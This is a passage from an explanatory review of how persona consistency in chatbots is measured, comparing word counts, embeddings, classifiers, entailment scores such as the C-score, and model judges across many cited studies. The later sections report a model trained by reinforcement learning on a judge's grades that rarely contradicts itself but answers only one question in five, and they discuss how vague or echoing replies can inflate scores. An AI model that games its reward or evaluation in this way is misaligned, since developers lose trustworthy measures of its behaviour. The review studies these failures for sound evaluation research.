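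A stricter version would keep the words in the prompt but apply them to someone else. For example, the prompt might read, "The last adviser was cautious and put safety first. You are bold and love a gamble." If the model still used "cautious" and "safety" often, the developer would know that having the words in the prompt was enough to raise the score. If it didn't, echo could still explain the original score, since a model may be more likely to repeat a description of itself than of someone else.

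Paraphrasing the persona deals with echo more directly. The developer could write, "You hate to gamble and always keep something in reserve," and still count "cautious" and "safety". If these words are still more common than with a bold persona, the model can't simply be copying them, because neither appears in the persona. But the model may infer the word "cautious" from the description and claim to be cautious without acting that way, as in "I'm a cautious person, but put it all in."

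The paraphrase also has to give the model the same task. Berczi and colleagues tried several wordings of the Voldemort prompt. Four of them told the model to speak or act as the character, and value drift ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. When the prompt was only "You are Lord Voldemort.", persona adoption was still 0.85, but value drift was 0.18. A researcher who treated the short prompt as a rewording of the others would conclude that the persona was unstable, but the drift may have been lower only because the prompt didn't tell the model to answer as Voldemort would. All these wordings contain the character's name, so they test whether the result depends on the phrasing, but not what happens when the model has no name to copy.

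Sometimes a developer can avoid the problem by asking for an answer that the model can't copy from the persona. For example, the developer could ask the chatbot what percentage of the savings to put into the start-up. A model that gives reply D would have to answer 100, while one that gives reply A might answer 5, and neither number appears in the persona. This works only if the persona implies a choice that a number or a fixed option can express. The developer should also ask what percentage to keep out of the start-up, to check that the model doesn't give the same number both times.

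## Do embeddings, classifiers and entailment models correct the errors?

Researchers used embeddings, trained classifiers and entailment models to score personas before model judges became common. All three should do better than a word count on reply B, the cautious advice that contains no word for caution. Only entailment models are designed to catch reply C, in which the chatbot argues against caution. None is designed to catch reply D, in which the chatbot repeats its persona and then ignores it.

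### Sentence embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a sentence. A program learns the numbers from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. "Cautious" and "prudent" therefore end up close together. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom corrects for their lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A researcher can score a persona by calculating the similarity between the reply and the persona description.

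Embeddings should reduce the problem of synonyms, but negation can remain as much of a problem as before. A simple way to embed a sentence is to average the embeddings of its words, with less weight for common words. "I have a dog" and "I do not have a dog" then differ only by "do" and "not". Suppose that "dog" has a weight of 1, the other words have weights of 0.2, and the embeddings of different words are unrelated. The two sentences then have a similarity of 0.97, even though they contradict each other.

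More sophisticated embeddings can record the difference if trained to. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) tested InferSent, a program that embeds two sentences separately and then uses a classifier to decide whether they agree, contradict each other or are unrelated. On pairs of sentences from conversations, InferSent was right about 90% of the time when it had been trained on similar pairs, but only 47% of the time when it had been trained on image captions. So an embedding can contain the information needed to detect a contradiction, but cosine similarity alone may not use it.

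Even for synonyms, the improvement can be small. *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (Deng, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared several scores with people's ratings of how well 8,784 rewritten Yelp reviews preserved the content of the originals. BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings, correlated with the ratings at 0.52, and a score that counts shared words correlated at 0.48. The rewrites were supposed to reverse the sentiment of the reviews, so these figures can't show whether BERTScore would penalize a reversed opinion.

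Embedding scores can also depend heavily on length. In another test, Deng and colleagues matched each word of a chatbot's reply with the most similar word in the persona or the conversation so far. The sum of these similarities correlated at 0.50 with people's ratings of how interesting the reply was, but the average correlated at only 0.15. The number of words in the reply correlated at 0.39 with the same ratings.

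A reply that only repeats the persona description gets a similarity of 1, the highest possible score. Reply D adds only a few words of reckless advice to its self-description, so it would probably score higher than reply B.

### Classifiers trained on examples

A classifier learns from labelled examples which texts go with a persona or trait. If cautious advisers in the examples often tell people to set money aside, the classifier can learn to recognize reply B without anyone adding "aside" to a list. It can learn about negation only if its input preserves some word order, and many classifiers receive just word counts. A classifier may also make echo worse if its examples come from models that habitually restate their personas, because the restatement is the easiest thing to learn.

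*Fundamental Exploration of Evaluation Metrics for Persona Characteristics of Text Utterances* (Miyazaki, Kanno and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct comparison of a classifier with overlap scores. The personas were ten characters from two Japanese anime series, *Sword Art Online* and *Case Closed*. Crowdworkers who knew the series wrote conversations in character. Each of 998 lines was paired with each of the five characters from its series, and five other people judged whether the character was likely to say it. The human score for each pair was the number who said yes, from 0 to 5.

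This table shows how six automatic scores correlated with the human scores. The averages over the ten characters are calculated from the published correlations, and the sign for perplexity is reversed so that higher is better for every score.

| Score | What it measures | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker probability | A classifier's estimate that the character said the line | 0.20 to 0.67 | 0.41 |
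| Term salience | Use of word pairs typical of the character | 0.11 to 0.48 | 0.29 |
| MaxBLEU | Overlap with the most similar line from the series | −0.01 to 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Perplexity | How probable the line is under a language model trained on the character's lines | 0.01 to 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Persona-F1 | Words shared with a description of the character | −0.10 to 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Persona coverage | The same, with more weight for rare words | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.01 |

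Miyazaki and colleagues proposed the first two scores themselves. Term salience needs no training, only a sample of each character's lines. For each pair of neighbouring words, it is:

salience = share of the character's lines with the pair × log(number of characters / number who use the pair)

A word pair that all five characters use has a salience of 0, because log(5/5) is 0. A line's score is the average salience of its word pairs.

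The classifier did best, although it is hardly more sophisticated than a word count. It is a logistic regression that uses single words and ignores their order, yet it beat perplexity, which came from a much larger neural network. Its advantage over the overlap scores therefore probably came from training on examples of how the characters talk, rather than from capturing what the lines meant. For *Case Closed*, the researchers had only 62 lines per character to train and test it.

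The overlap scores were unlikely to do well in this test because the descriptions came from Wikipedia and contained facts, such as a character's birthday and home town, that rarely come up in a chat about films. Miyazaki and colleagues expected these scores to be unsuitable and reported them only as supplementary information.

The successful scores relied heavily on style. The character Kirito stands out because he uses a masculine Japanese word for "I", and Heiji because he speaks a strong regional dialect. These habits are fair evidence of who is speaking, and the human judges could use them too. But the classifier would probably also accept a line in Heiji's dialect that contradicted his life story. The study tested neither sentence embeddings nor entailment models, and people wrote all the lines, so the results may not carry over to text written by language models.

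### Entailment models and Dialogue NLI

An entailment model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it, a task called natural language inference (NLI). Unlike a similarity score, the model has a separate label for contradiction, so it should be able to distinguish "I have a dog" from "I do not have a dog".

Welleck and colleagues created Dialogue NLI to train entailment models on conversation. Its sentences come from Persona-Chat, a collection of chats between crowdworkers who each played a persona described in about five sentences, such as "I am a vegetarian". Workers summarized each persona sentence as a triple, so that "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). A program then linked a line from the chats to a triple if the two shared a key word or had very similar embeddings. It searched only lines by speakers whose persona included the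 fact, and who therefore had little reason to deny it.

Two sentences that share a triple are labelled as entailment. The researchers produced contradictions by changing one part of a triple: the relation (liking cooking or disliking it), an attribute (short or tall) or a number (three sisters or four). Neutral pairs include small talk, such as "how are you today?" paired with a fact about espresso. The training set has 310,110 pairs.

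Their definition of contradiction is broader than the logical one. It includes any two statements that the same persona is unlikely to make, such as looking forward to a basketball game and disliking sporting events. This suits personas, because the anxious patient who loves a crowded festival breaks character even though the two traits are logically compatible.

But many of the labels are doubtful. When three workers checked each of the 16,500 test pairs, a majority agreed with the label for only 75% of them. The figure was 66% for contradictions between a chat line and a persona sentence that were made by changing the relation or the thing described. The training labels follow the same rules, so they presumably contain similar errors.

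The best model, ESIM, was right on 92% of the test pairs that the workers had confirmed. This is weak evidence that it handles negation, because only 323 of the 12,376 confirmed pairs are contradictions made by changing the relation, such as "like" and "dislike" or "have" and "not have". A model could get all 323 wrong and still be right on 97% of the confirmed pairs.

In a second, more informative test, Welleck and colleagues had a dialogue model choose among 31 candidate replies, then used ESIM to lower the ranking of any candidate it judged contradictory. For personas' possessions, where candidates included denials such as not having a dog, the share of contradictory choices fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. It fell from 17.6% to 4.1% for likes and from 8.0% to 5.7% for personal attributes. Kim, Kim and Kim later used the same kind of reply-selection task.

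These contradictions came from the same rules as the training data, which made the test easier for ESIM. When people chatted with the dialogue model and marked its contradictions, the share of contradictory lines fell from 23% to 19%, or from 25% to 16% after correcting for differences between raters. Each version had only 100 conversations, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Entailment models probably help with negation, but less than the automatic test suggests.

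### The C-score

The C-score uses an entailment model to compare a reply with every sentence of the persona. Han, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *PersonaPKT*, credit it to a 2019 paper by Madotto and colleagues, which they cite as showing that it agrees with human ratings. In their version, a persona sentence adds 1 if the reply implies it, subtracts 1 if the reply contradicts it, and otherwise adds 0:

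C = sum of the labels (+1, 0 or −1) over all persona sentences

Suppose the persona is "I am a nurse. I have two dogs. I hate flying. I love jazz." The model replies, "I'm a nurse with two dogs, and I enjoy nothing more than a long flight." The labels are +1, +1, −1 and 0, so C = 1. The reply "I love jazz more than anything" also scores 1, although it contradicts nothing. Because C is a sum, restating one persona fact cancels out contradicting another, and replies that restate as many facts as possible score highest.

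The entailment model's errors also accumulate when it checks a reply against several persona sentences. The model in *PersonaPKT* was right on 88.43% of its test pairs. If its errors were independent, it would label all five sentences of a typical persona correctly for about 54% of replies.

Han and colleagues compared eight ways of building a persona chatbot and found a clear case where the C-score failed. A method that gave the model very little training had the highest C-score, 0.28. But when people rated replies as contradictory (−1), neutral (0) or consistent (1), its average was only 0.12, lower than that of five other methods. Many of its replies repeated sentences with words that fit the persona. According to Han and colleagues, this text got high C-scores, while people tended to ignore the repetition.

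Han and colleagues give the example of a persona who teaches first grade and whose father is a preacher. They describe the chatbot's reply as repeating "he is a preacher", but the reply they print contains that sentence once and then "i am a preacher" three times, which is false of the persona. Each persona sentence can add only one point, so repetition can't raise the sum directly. Presumably the repeated keywords made the entailment model more likely to register a match. The chatbot had learned from sample conversations and wasn't given the persona description, so it wasn't strictly echoing a prompt, but echoing one could cause the same error in an entailment model.

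Simple overlap scores can sometimes do better than this failure suggests. In Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2023), *WHAT, WHEN, and HOW to Ground*, a Korean chatbot had to remember facts about its user and mention them at suitable moments. People counted 203 personalized replies out of 500 by one version and 160 out of 543 by another. Persona coverage, an overlap score, was also lower for the second version, at 0.046 compared with 0.05. Kwon and colleagues conclude that automatic scores are accurate enough for a real service.

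Two versions are too few to support that conclusion, since any score has a 50% chance of putting two systems in the right order. Coverage also fell by only 8%, while the share of personalized replies fell by 27%. The task suited word overlap, because about 80% of the personalized replies stayed close to the wording of the user's persona and only one contradicted it. Under these conditions, counting shared words is a reasonable way to estimate how often a chatbot uses a persona, but it can't show whether the chatbot uses it sensibly. Raters thought that 14% of the first version's closely worded replies did not use the persona sensibly.

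### Ranking systems and judging replies

A score can agree closely with people's average ratings of chatbots but hardly at all with their ratings of individual replies. Deng and colleagues compared people's ratings of how engaging 300 replies were with an F1 score for the words each reply shared with a reply written by a person. The replies came from five systems on Persona-Chat. The correlation was 0.05 across individual replies and 0.996 across the five systems' averages.

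This is possible because accidental matches matter less in an average, here over 60 replies per system, just as they did in Fischer and colleagues' pooled counts. If every system has the same number of replies and the score can't distinguish at all between good and bad replies by the same system, the two correlations are related as follows:

correlation by reply = correlation by system × √(s × h)

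Here s is the share of the variation in scores that lies between systems, and h is the same share for the human ratings. If both shares are 5% and the correlation by system is 0.996, the correlation by reply is 0.996 × 0.05, or about 0.05. A result like the one for F1 could therefore come from a score that can't distinguish between replies from the same system.

For some scores, the correlation with the ratings changes sign between individual replies and whole systems. BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words, correlated with the ratings at −0.14 by reply and 0.84 by system. A developer who used it to choose between two replies from the same chatbot would tend to pick the less engaging one.

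High correlations across five systems can also arise by chance. Deng and colleagues list nine scores that compare replies with human-written ones, and the scores' system-level correlations range from 0.17 to 0.996. One very good or very bad system can account for most of a high correlation. These results concern how engaging a reply is, so they don't show that F1 can rank systems by persona consistency.

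The results in *PersonaPKT* do concern consistency, but the correlation between C-scores and human ratings depends heavily on which systems are included. The averages correlate at 0.81 across all eight methods, but at −0.22 without the two methods that hardly expressed the personas and scored about 0 on both measures. The C-score could distinguish chatbots that used their personas from those that didn't, but it couldn't rank the ones that did as human raters ranked them.

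Researchers still use the C-score. In *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use it to evaluate a new training method and to decide when to stop training. To check the score, they measured the accuracy of their entailment models, which was 84.1% for English and 82.3% for Chinese. They also had two annotators separately rate the persona consistency of 100 samples from 1 to 3. Agreement between the annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.62.

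Their English results cover 27 systems, mostly variants of old models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Across all 27, average C-scores and human ratings correlate at 0.48. The correlation is 0.78 for the six Llama variants but −0.30 for the six variants of DialoGPT, an older dialogue model. The DialoGPT variant with the lowest C-score, 0.085, had the highest human rating for consistency, 2.13. The variant trained with the new method had the highest C-score of the six, 0.585, but a rating of 2.00.

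Li and colleagues also reversed the direction of the test, so that a persona sentence adds 1 if it implies the reply, not if the reply implies it. "I have a dog named Pedro" implies "I have a dog", but not the other way round. Few persona sentences imply everything in a natural reply, because most replies add something new. One reply by Google's Gemini Flash mentioned two facts from the persona, working in healthcare and being five feet tall, but its C-score was 0. A reply by another model with the same persona mentioned being a nurse and scored −1, although a nurse works in healthcare. Both annotators gave each reply 2 out of 3 for consistency.

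## What does grading by another model add?

An entailment model applies the same three labels to any pair of sentences, whereas a researcher can tell a model judge in plain language who the persona is, what the user asked and what should count as keeping the persona. In the example of the cautious financial chatbot, a judge could accept the advice to set six months' pay aside, even though that reply contains no word for caution. It could also reject the reply in which the chatbot calls itself cautious and then recommends investing everything.

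Whether a judge does this in practice depends on its rubric (the grading instructions) and on how much of the conversation it reads.

### From a line of dialogue to a score

Abdulhai and colleagues published the prompts for their judge, the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. To measure fit with the persona, they give the judge a sentence about the scenario, the persona description and one line by the speaker. The judge describes the intention behind the line, explains in one sentence whether it suits the persona, and answers YES if there is a contradiction or NO if there isn't. A NO counts as 1 in the fit score and a YES as 0.

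Other researchers have the judge read the whole conversation, grade on a scale from 1 to 5, or grade each sentence. They may look at the spread of the grades as well as the average. These choices affect which errors the score can reveal.

One of the personas is Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin, works for a brewery and enjoys hiking and camping. In the model's reply, he comes from the Pacific Northwest, spent his summers hiking and camping there, and now works for a search-and-rescue non-profit. The words "hiking" and "camping" would raise an overlap score. The judge rejected the reply and gave the wrong home region and job as its reasons.

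But the judge reads each line without the rest of the conversation. When Ethan later explains how he joined the non-profit, he is continuing the invented career, and the judge accepts the line because an interest in conservation suits him. Three of his five lines pass, so he scores 0.6.

In another conversation, a model played Deborah, a community liaison in West Virginia. It copied its partner's sentence about finding solace, "as a community liaison", in the parks around Duluth. The job title raised the line's overlap with her persona, but the judge rejected the line because Deborah doesn't live in Duluth.

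The judge could mark down the false location because it was a contradiction. A reply that only repeats the persona would get full marks under this rubric because it contradicts nothing. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking the judge separately about what a model claims to be and what it does. Berczi and colleagues did this when they scored Voldemort's identity separately from his values.

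### Three scorers, one set of conversations

Han, Kwon and Gratch applied a trained classifier, a model judge and LIWC to the same conversations, so the three methods can be compared directly. The classifier uses embeddings from BERT, an older language model, and labels each utterance as showing a trait or not. The judge also reads a description of the task, for example that the speaker wants a refund.

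| | LIWC | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Words | Single utterances | The conversation and a description of the task |
| Returns | A rate for each word category | Trait present or absent | A rating from 1 to 5 for each trait, with a short reason |
| High and low personas differ most in | No task in particular | Small talk | Small talk and the museum task |
| They differ less in | No task in particular | The refund dispute and the museum task | The refund dispute and the conversation with someone in distress |

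The table of LIWC results has 17 combinations of trait and word category, each measured in four tasks, and all 68 differences run in the direction that research on people predicts. Han, Kwon and Gratch included only categories that a meta-analysis had already linked to the traits. That is a sensible way to choose what to test, but we can't tell from the results whether the prompts also changed words that should have stayed the same.

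The rates are also suspiciously similar across tasks. Agreeable personas use positive emotion words at a rate of 10.3 or 10.4 in all four tasks, although one is an angry dispute. Personas open to experience use leisure words at a rate of 1.2 in small talk, which includes a question about free time, and 1.1 when demanding a refund. Disagreeable personas swear at a rate of 1.0 in every task, even when comforting someone.

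Han, Kwon and Gratch suggest that LIWC shows little variation because each trait has its own set of word categories. Separate categories make traits hard to compare, but they can't explain why the same category has almost the same rate in such different conversations. The calculation or the table may contain an error, so the results are poor evidence that word counts miss the effect of context.

The neuroticism results have a different problem, which is that the word counts don't match the prompt. The prompt describes personas high in neuroticism as anxious, moody and insecure, but in small talk they use negative emotion words at a rate of 2.5, compared with 4.3 for personas low in neuroticism. They also say "I" less often. However, a separate measure of emotional tone found that the personas high in neuroticism sounded more negative.

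Reversed labels would explain this. The meta-analysis reports correlations with emotional stability instead of neuroticism, and emotionally stable people use "I" and anxiety words slightly less. If the "high" figures belong to the emotionally stable personas, they match both the prompt and the research on people. Han, Kwon and Gratch don't discuss the discrepancy.

The classifier and the judge improve on LIWC by scoring all five traits on a common scale, so a researcher can test whether extraversion comes across more clearly than openness. On the museum task, however, the judge's scores differed greatly between personas, while the classifier's differed less. The judge's scores may be more accurate, since personality in a joint decision could show in how someone bargains over several turns, which a classifier that labels one utterance at a time would miss.

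The speakers' behaviour gives this explanation some support. Extraverted personas reached agreement in 80% of the museum conversations and introverted ones in 40%. But every agreement rate in the study is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten conversations for each version of a persona, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

The judge's results might also be partly due to prompt echo. Its rubric defines high neuroticism as "anxious, moody, insecure", and the persona prompt for high neuroticism begins with the same three words. A speaker who said they felt anxious and insecure would match the rubric without behaving anxiously. A rubric that described behaviour, such as asking for reassurance, would be a better test. Han, Kwon and Gratch don't report comparing the judge's ratings with people's, so their study doesn't show whether the judge or the classifier was right.

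### Lapses within a reply

A single grade for a long text can hide a persona that swings between extremes, just as an average word count can. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, therefore had GPT-4o rate each sentence of a reply on the relevant trait from 1 to 5. They left out sentences that revealed nothing about the trait and calculated two scores from the rest:

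accuracy = sentences in the target range / all rated sentences

internal consistency = 1 − standard deviation of the ratings / 2

The target range is the top, middle or bottom third of the scale, depending on the persona. Suppose a model plays someone who is neither extraverted nor introverted, and the judge rates each of its four sentences 3. The average is 3, and accuracy and internal consistency are both 1. If the ratings are 5, 1, 5 and 1, the average is still 3, but accuracy and internal consistency are both 0.

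Shin and colleagues illustrate this with two diary entries that GPT-4o wrote for such a persona. In one, the writer has an uneventful day with a few conversations and an evening of reading. In the other, the writer enjoys coffee with friends, finds it draining, loves a brainstorming session, suddenly wants to be alone, then goes out and half regrets it. Both entries get a neutral grade when each is graded as a whole. When each sentence is graded separately, the first entry gets full marks, while the second scores 0 for accuracy and 0.06 for internal consistency.

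Grading each sentence adds most when a persona is moderate, because opposite lapses can cancel out in the overall rating. When GPT-4o played someone neither emotionally stable nor neurotic, its essays had an average rating of 3.41, in the neutral range, but only 9% of the rated sentences were in that range. Most personas show no such gap, and accuracy by sentence correlated at 0.91 with accuracy by whole reply across the models and personas.

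It's debatable, though, whether the second diary entry is out of character. Fleeson's findings suggest that someone in the middle of the scale would have both sociable and solitary moments, so the second writer may be more believable than the first. A low internal consistency score shows that the text varies, but a researcher still has to decide how much variation fits the persona.

GPT-4o also had trouble playing unflattering personas. When it wrote social media posts as a careless person, only 15% of its rated sentences scored as careless, whereas 98% scored as conscientious when it played a conscientious person. Shin and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and harmless makes it harder for them to express undesirable traits.

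Six people checked the ratings by comparing 250 pairs of sentences to which GPT-4o had given different scores and choosing the sentence that showed more of the trait. Their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's (rank correlations, Kendall's tau, between 0.67 and 0.76). This supports the order of the ratings but not the boundaries between low, neutral and high, which accuracy depends on. If GPT-4o rarely gives a 3, neutral personas will look worse than they are. The filter could have a similar effect, because a neutral persona may write many sentences that reveal nothing about the trait.

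Grading by sentence also removes context. "I stayed until the end" has a different meaning after a sentence about a party than after one about a tax seminar. Shin and colleagues present their scores as a supplement to whole-reply grades.

### Contradictions across turns

For Abdulhai and colleagues' contradiction score, the judge model reads the conversation so far and lists any of the speaker's earlier lines that clearly conflict with the latest one. A word count can't detect a conflict between a line about being an only child and a later one about visiting a sister, because neither line is wrong on its own.

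The check for gradual drift is weaker than its definition suggests. The judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona, but according to the published prompts, the model playing the persona answers them with the persona description still in its context. If a simulated patient had become enthusiastic about parties, the model could therefore still take the right answer from the description.

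Abdulhai and colleagues compared the judge with 30 people, who rated excerpts from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent). Ratings of 4 or more counted as consistent. This table shows how often the judge agreed with people on whether excerpts fit the persona, and how often people agreed with one another in the same setting.

| Setting | Judge and people | Kappa | People and people | Kappa |
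|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual conversation | 74.55% | 0.504 | 71.34% | 0.213 |
| Student and teacher | 90.00% | 0.697 | 70.82% | 0.242 |
| Patient and therapist | 88.18% | 0.453 | 74.93% | 0.259 |

The judge seems to agree with people more than people agree with one another. This can happen if the judge is compared with the consensus of several people, since individual mistakes tend to cancel out. The average kappa between people was only 0.303, which suggests that many excerpts were hard to classify or that people had different ideas of consistency. This low agreement also makes people's judgments an uncertain standard.

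The exact figures are also uncertain, because the paper's tables and text disagree. In the tables, kappa averages 0.552 between the judge and people, and 0.303 between people. The text gives 0.400 and 0.063. In both versions, the judge agrees with people more than people agree with each other, but a kappa of 0.063 would mean that people agreed barely more than expected by chance.

### Training a model on its grades

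A score that a computer can calculate for every line can also be used to train a model. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that each line it generated in conversation would earn a higher grade from the judge for fit with the persona. The trained model scored 58.5% higher than the untrained one in casual conversation, 20.6% higher as a student and 37.6% higher as a patient.

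These are large gains. If the baseline in casual conversation was the paper's 0.619 for the untrained model, the trained model scored about 0.98. But the score that improved was also the training reward. A model can raise it by staying in character, or by learning to write lines that the judge model doesn't mark as inconsistent. Vague lines are an easy way to do that, because they contain nothing specific enough to contradict a biography. Abdulhai and colleagues noticed a similar trade-off before training, when Llama's conversations were less consistent than those of other models but also more complex. They also had people rate ten conversations by the trained model, and report that these ratings confirm the improvement.

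A later study tested the trained model in a different way. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, questioned simulated people as an interrogator would. A model first asks ten questions about matters such as age, work and family, and then 40 more, each of which follows up on earlier answers. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides whether each answer contradicts anything the speaker has said before, and also whether it is a real answer. "I'd rather not say" doesn't count as one, nor does a reply that has nothing to do with the question. The two results are then combined:

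non-contradiction = 1 − share of answers that contradict earlier ones

cooperativeness = share of questions with a real answer

internal consistency = 2 × non-contradiction × cooperativeness / (non-contradiction + cooperativeness)

This kind of average, the harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of the two values. A speaker who evades every question scores 0, no matter how rarely they contradict themselves. Kim and colleagues tested ten personas from each of eight sources and asked 63 real people the same kind of questions. The table shows results for the people and four of the eight groups of personas.

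| Group | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Nemotron (synthetic personas) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Character.ai (a commercial service) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Twin 2K 500 (built from survey answers) | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| The model trained by Abdulhai and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Five of the eight groups would look more consistent than real people if the measure were non-contradiction alone, but none does once cooperativeness is included. The model trained for consistency almost never contradicted itself, but it gave a real answer to only one question in five.

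Kim and colleagues did not test the same model without the training, so they cannot show that the training caused the evasiveness. The original model might have been just as evasive under this kind of questioning. The result does show that a persona can score high for avoiding contradictions while hardly answering. When the interviewer repeated the opening questions at the end, the trained model's answers matched its earlier ones only 14% of the time.

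The judge can also catch contradictions that involve more than two statements. One persona named a spouse, later said that this person had died in 2004, and then dated the marriage certificate to 2018. These statements conflict only when all three are taken together, so a check that compares lines in pairs would miss the contradiction, as would an entailment model that processes two sentences at a time.

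Penalizing evasion is a problem when the persona should be evasive. The patient with social anxiety might refuse to tell a stranger a spouse's name, which would lower the model's score even though it was playing the part well. Kim and colleagues told both the models and the people to answer sincerely, which makes the comparison fair but limits it to cooperative personas. They also leave out personality and values, arguing that an extravert can prefer to stay at home without contradiction. Their method would therefore detect a change in the patient's age but not a new fondness for crowds.

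This kind of testing costs much more than counting words. Interviewing and grading one persona with commercial models cost an average of $0.54 to $1.59, depending on the group, and took 14 minutes to about three hours.

### Support for a value

A value dictionary can't distinguish support for a value from opposition to it, but a judge model can grade the position the text takes. The rubric can also exclude declarations such as "I value security" and base the grade on what the reply recommends, so that a reply doesn't get credit for only echoing the language of a value.

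*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses two grades for each value. Similarity, from 1 to 6, measures how far the reply is in line with the value. Valence, from −2 to +2, measures whether the reply criticizes or defends it. Suppose a model recommends a surveillance programme but calls it a regrettable intrusion justified only by an emergency. The reply is in line with security but defends it only half-heartedly, and a single grade would blur that difference.

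Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1,440 questions in which two of Schwartz's values conflict. In one scenario, a government wants to collect everyone's data to prevent terrorism. The models answered without a role, as someone who favours one side, such as a security official, and as someone who favours the other, such as a civil-rights activist. For 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the role favoured it, lower without a role, and lowest when the role opposed it.

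The results with roles suggest that the similarity and valence grades for a single reply can't distinguish a model that merely simulates a value from one that consistently endorses it, although Zhang and colleagues think the two grades together can. A model playing a security official can defend security wholeheartedly and get high grades on both. To find out whether the model holds to the value, a researcher has to remove the role and ask again.

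The judge was GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards, but its grades matched people's grades about as closely as people's grades matched each other. Three students, GPT-4o and a second model graded the same replies, and the correlations between pairs of graders ranged from 0.735 to 0.804.

Grading responses for the values they support doesn't settle which values a model puts first. In Zhang and colleagues' study, eight of the ten models had a lower relative similarity score for universalism in concrete conflicts than on a 40-item questionnaire, which fits the ranking that Chetvergov and colleagues found. But nine of the ten also scored lower on conformity, which ranked much higher outside the questionnaire than on it in Chetvergov and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues always set conformity against a value such as self-direction or hedonism, while Chetvergov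 and colleagues used more varied situations. The two studies also used different scorers and mostly different models.

### The same persona in different tasks

A judge model can apply one rubric to almost any text, so researchers can compare tasks that share little vocabulary. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five open models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or political stance. The models filled in surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, answered single questions, and took part in short chats. The surveys had their own scoring rules, and GPT-4o graded everything else.

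For each reply, GPT-4o chose a label, such as happy or sad, and rated its confidence from 1 to 4. A confidence of 1 or 2 counted as neutral. On 100 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, kappa between their labels and GPT-4o's was 0.68. They then measured how mixed the labels were:

entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all labels) / log(number of labels)

Here p is the share of replies with a given label. If all ten replies by a happy persona get the label "happy", entropy is 0. With nine happy replies and one sad one it is 0.47, and with five of each it is 1, the maximum. Low entropy means the replies are consistent with each other, but not necessarily with the persona. A model told to be careless would also have an entropy of 0 if it was conscientious in every reply. Reusens and colleagues therefore also report which label the replies tended to get.

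The models were most consistent in surveys, essays and social media posts, and less so when they answered questions or chatted. When they did either, the traits in the persona were not significantly more consistent than traits the persona never mentioned. A developer who tested a persona only with a survey would probably overestimate how well it holds up in conversation.

Part of this drop comes from how the study treats replies that reveal nothing about the persona. When a right-wing persona answers a question about its taste in music, for example, politics rarely comes up. Reusens and colleagues count a reply without politics as inconsistent, because they require the text to show the persona. Shin and colleagues would leave it out, and Abdulhai and colleagues would accept it, because it doesn't contradict the persona. The same reply could therefore lower a model's score, have no effect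 on it or raise it, depending on the method. Researchers could give the judge a separate label for "no evidence" and report how often it was used.

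## How far can a model's grades be trusted?

Even with a clear rubric, it is hard to tell whether a judge applies it correctly. The evidence looks contradictory, partly because researchers have tested models on two different tasks.

### Recognizing a trait and guessing the author's

To grade a persona, a judge has to recognize the trait that a text expresses. Psychologists who give a model someone's essay often want to know which traits the author has. If a shy student writes an exuberant forum post, a judge that calls the post extraverted labels it correctly, even though the label would be wrong for the student.

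In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the second task. The models read three kinds of text and labelled each writer as high or low on each of the Big Five personality traits. The texts were students' writing from the Essays collection (672 words on average), students' introductions on a course forum (89 words) and single Facebook statuses (17 words). The correct labels came from questionnaires the writers had filled in.

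For the largest test, GPT-5.4-mini labelled all 2,468 essays twice, once with the full text and once with most of the words about the subject masked.

| Trait | Correlation, full text | Correlation, masked text | Kappa, full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.168 | 0.158 | 0.124 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.220 | 0.121 | 0.220 |
| Extraversion | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| Agreeableness | 0.151 | 0.150 | 0.135 |
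| Neuroticism | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.044 |

About half of the authors were high on each trait, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A kappa of 0.220 means the model was right about conscientiousness for roughly 61% of them, and it was right about neuroticism for only 52%. The gap between the correlation and kappa for neuroticism also implies that the model gave about 96% of the authors the same label, which can't be seen from the correlation alone.

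These correlations are similar to those for word counts, where all 52 LIWC categories together predicted about as well as a single measure with a correlation of 0.23. The comparison slightly understates the model's accuracy, because dividing people into high and low groups discards information and usually lowers correlations. But the essays may have been in the models' training data, since the collection is public.

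Shorter texts gave even weaker results. For the Facebook statuses, only 4 of the 50 combinations of model, prompt and trait gave statistically significant results, and we would expect two or three by chance.

These results are a good reason not to treat a judge's rating of someone's messages as a measure of that person's personality, but they don't show that models are bad at grading personas. The essays may contain little information about their authors, and a persona prompt usually makes a trait much more obvious than it is in ordinary writing. For example, GPT-4 recognized extraversion in 97% of the *PersonaLLM* stories.

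### Which words a grade depends on

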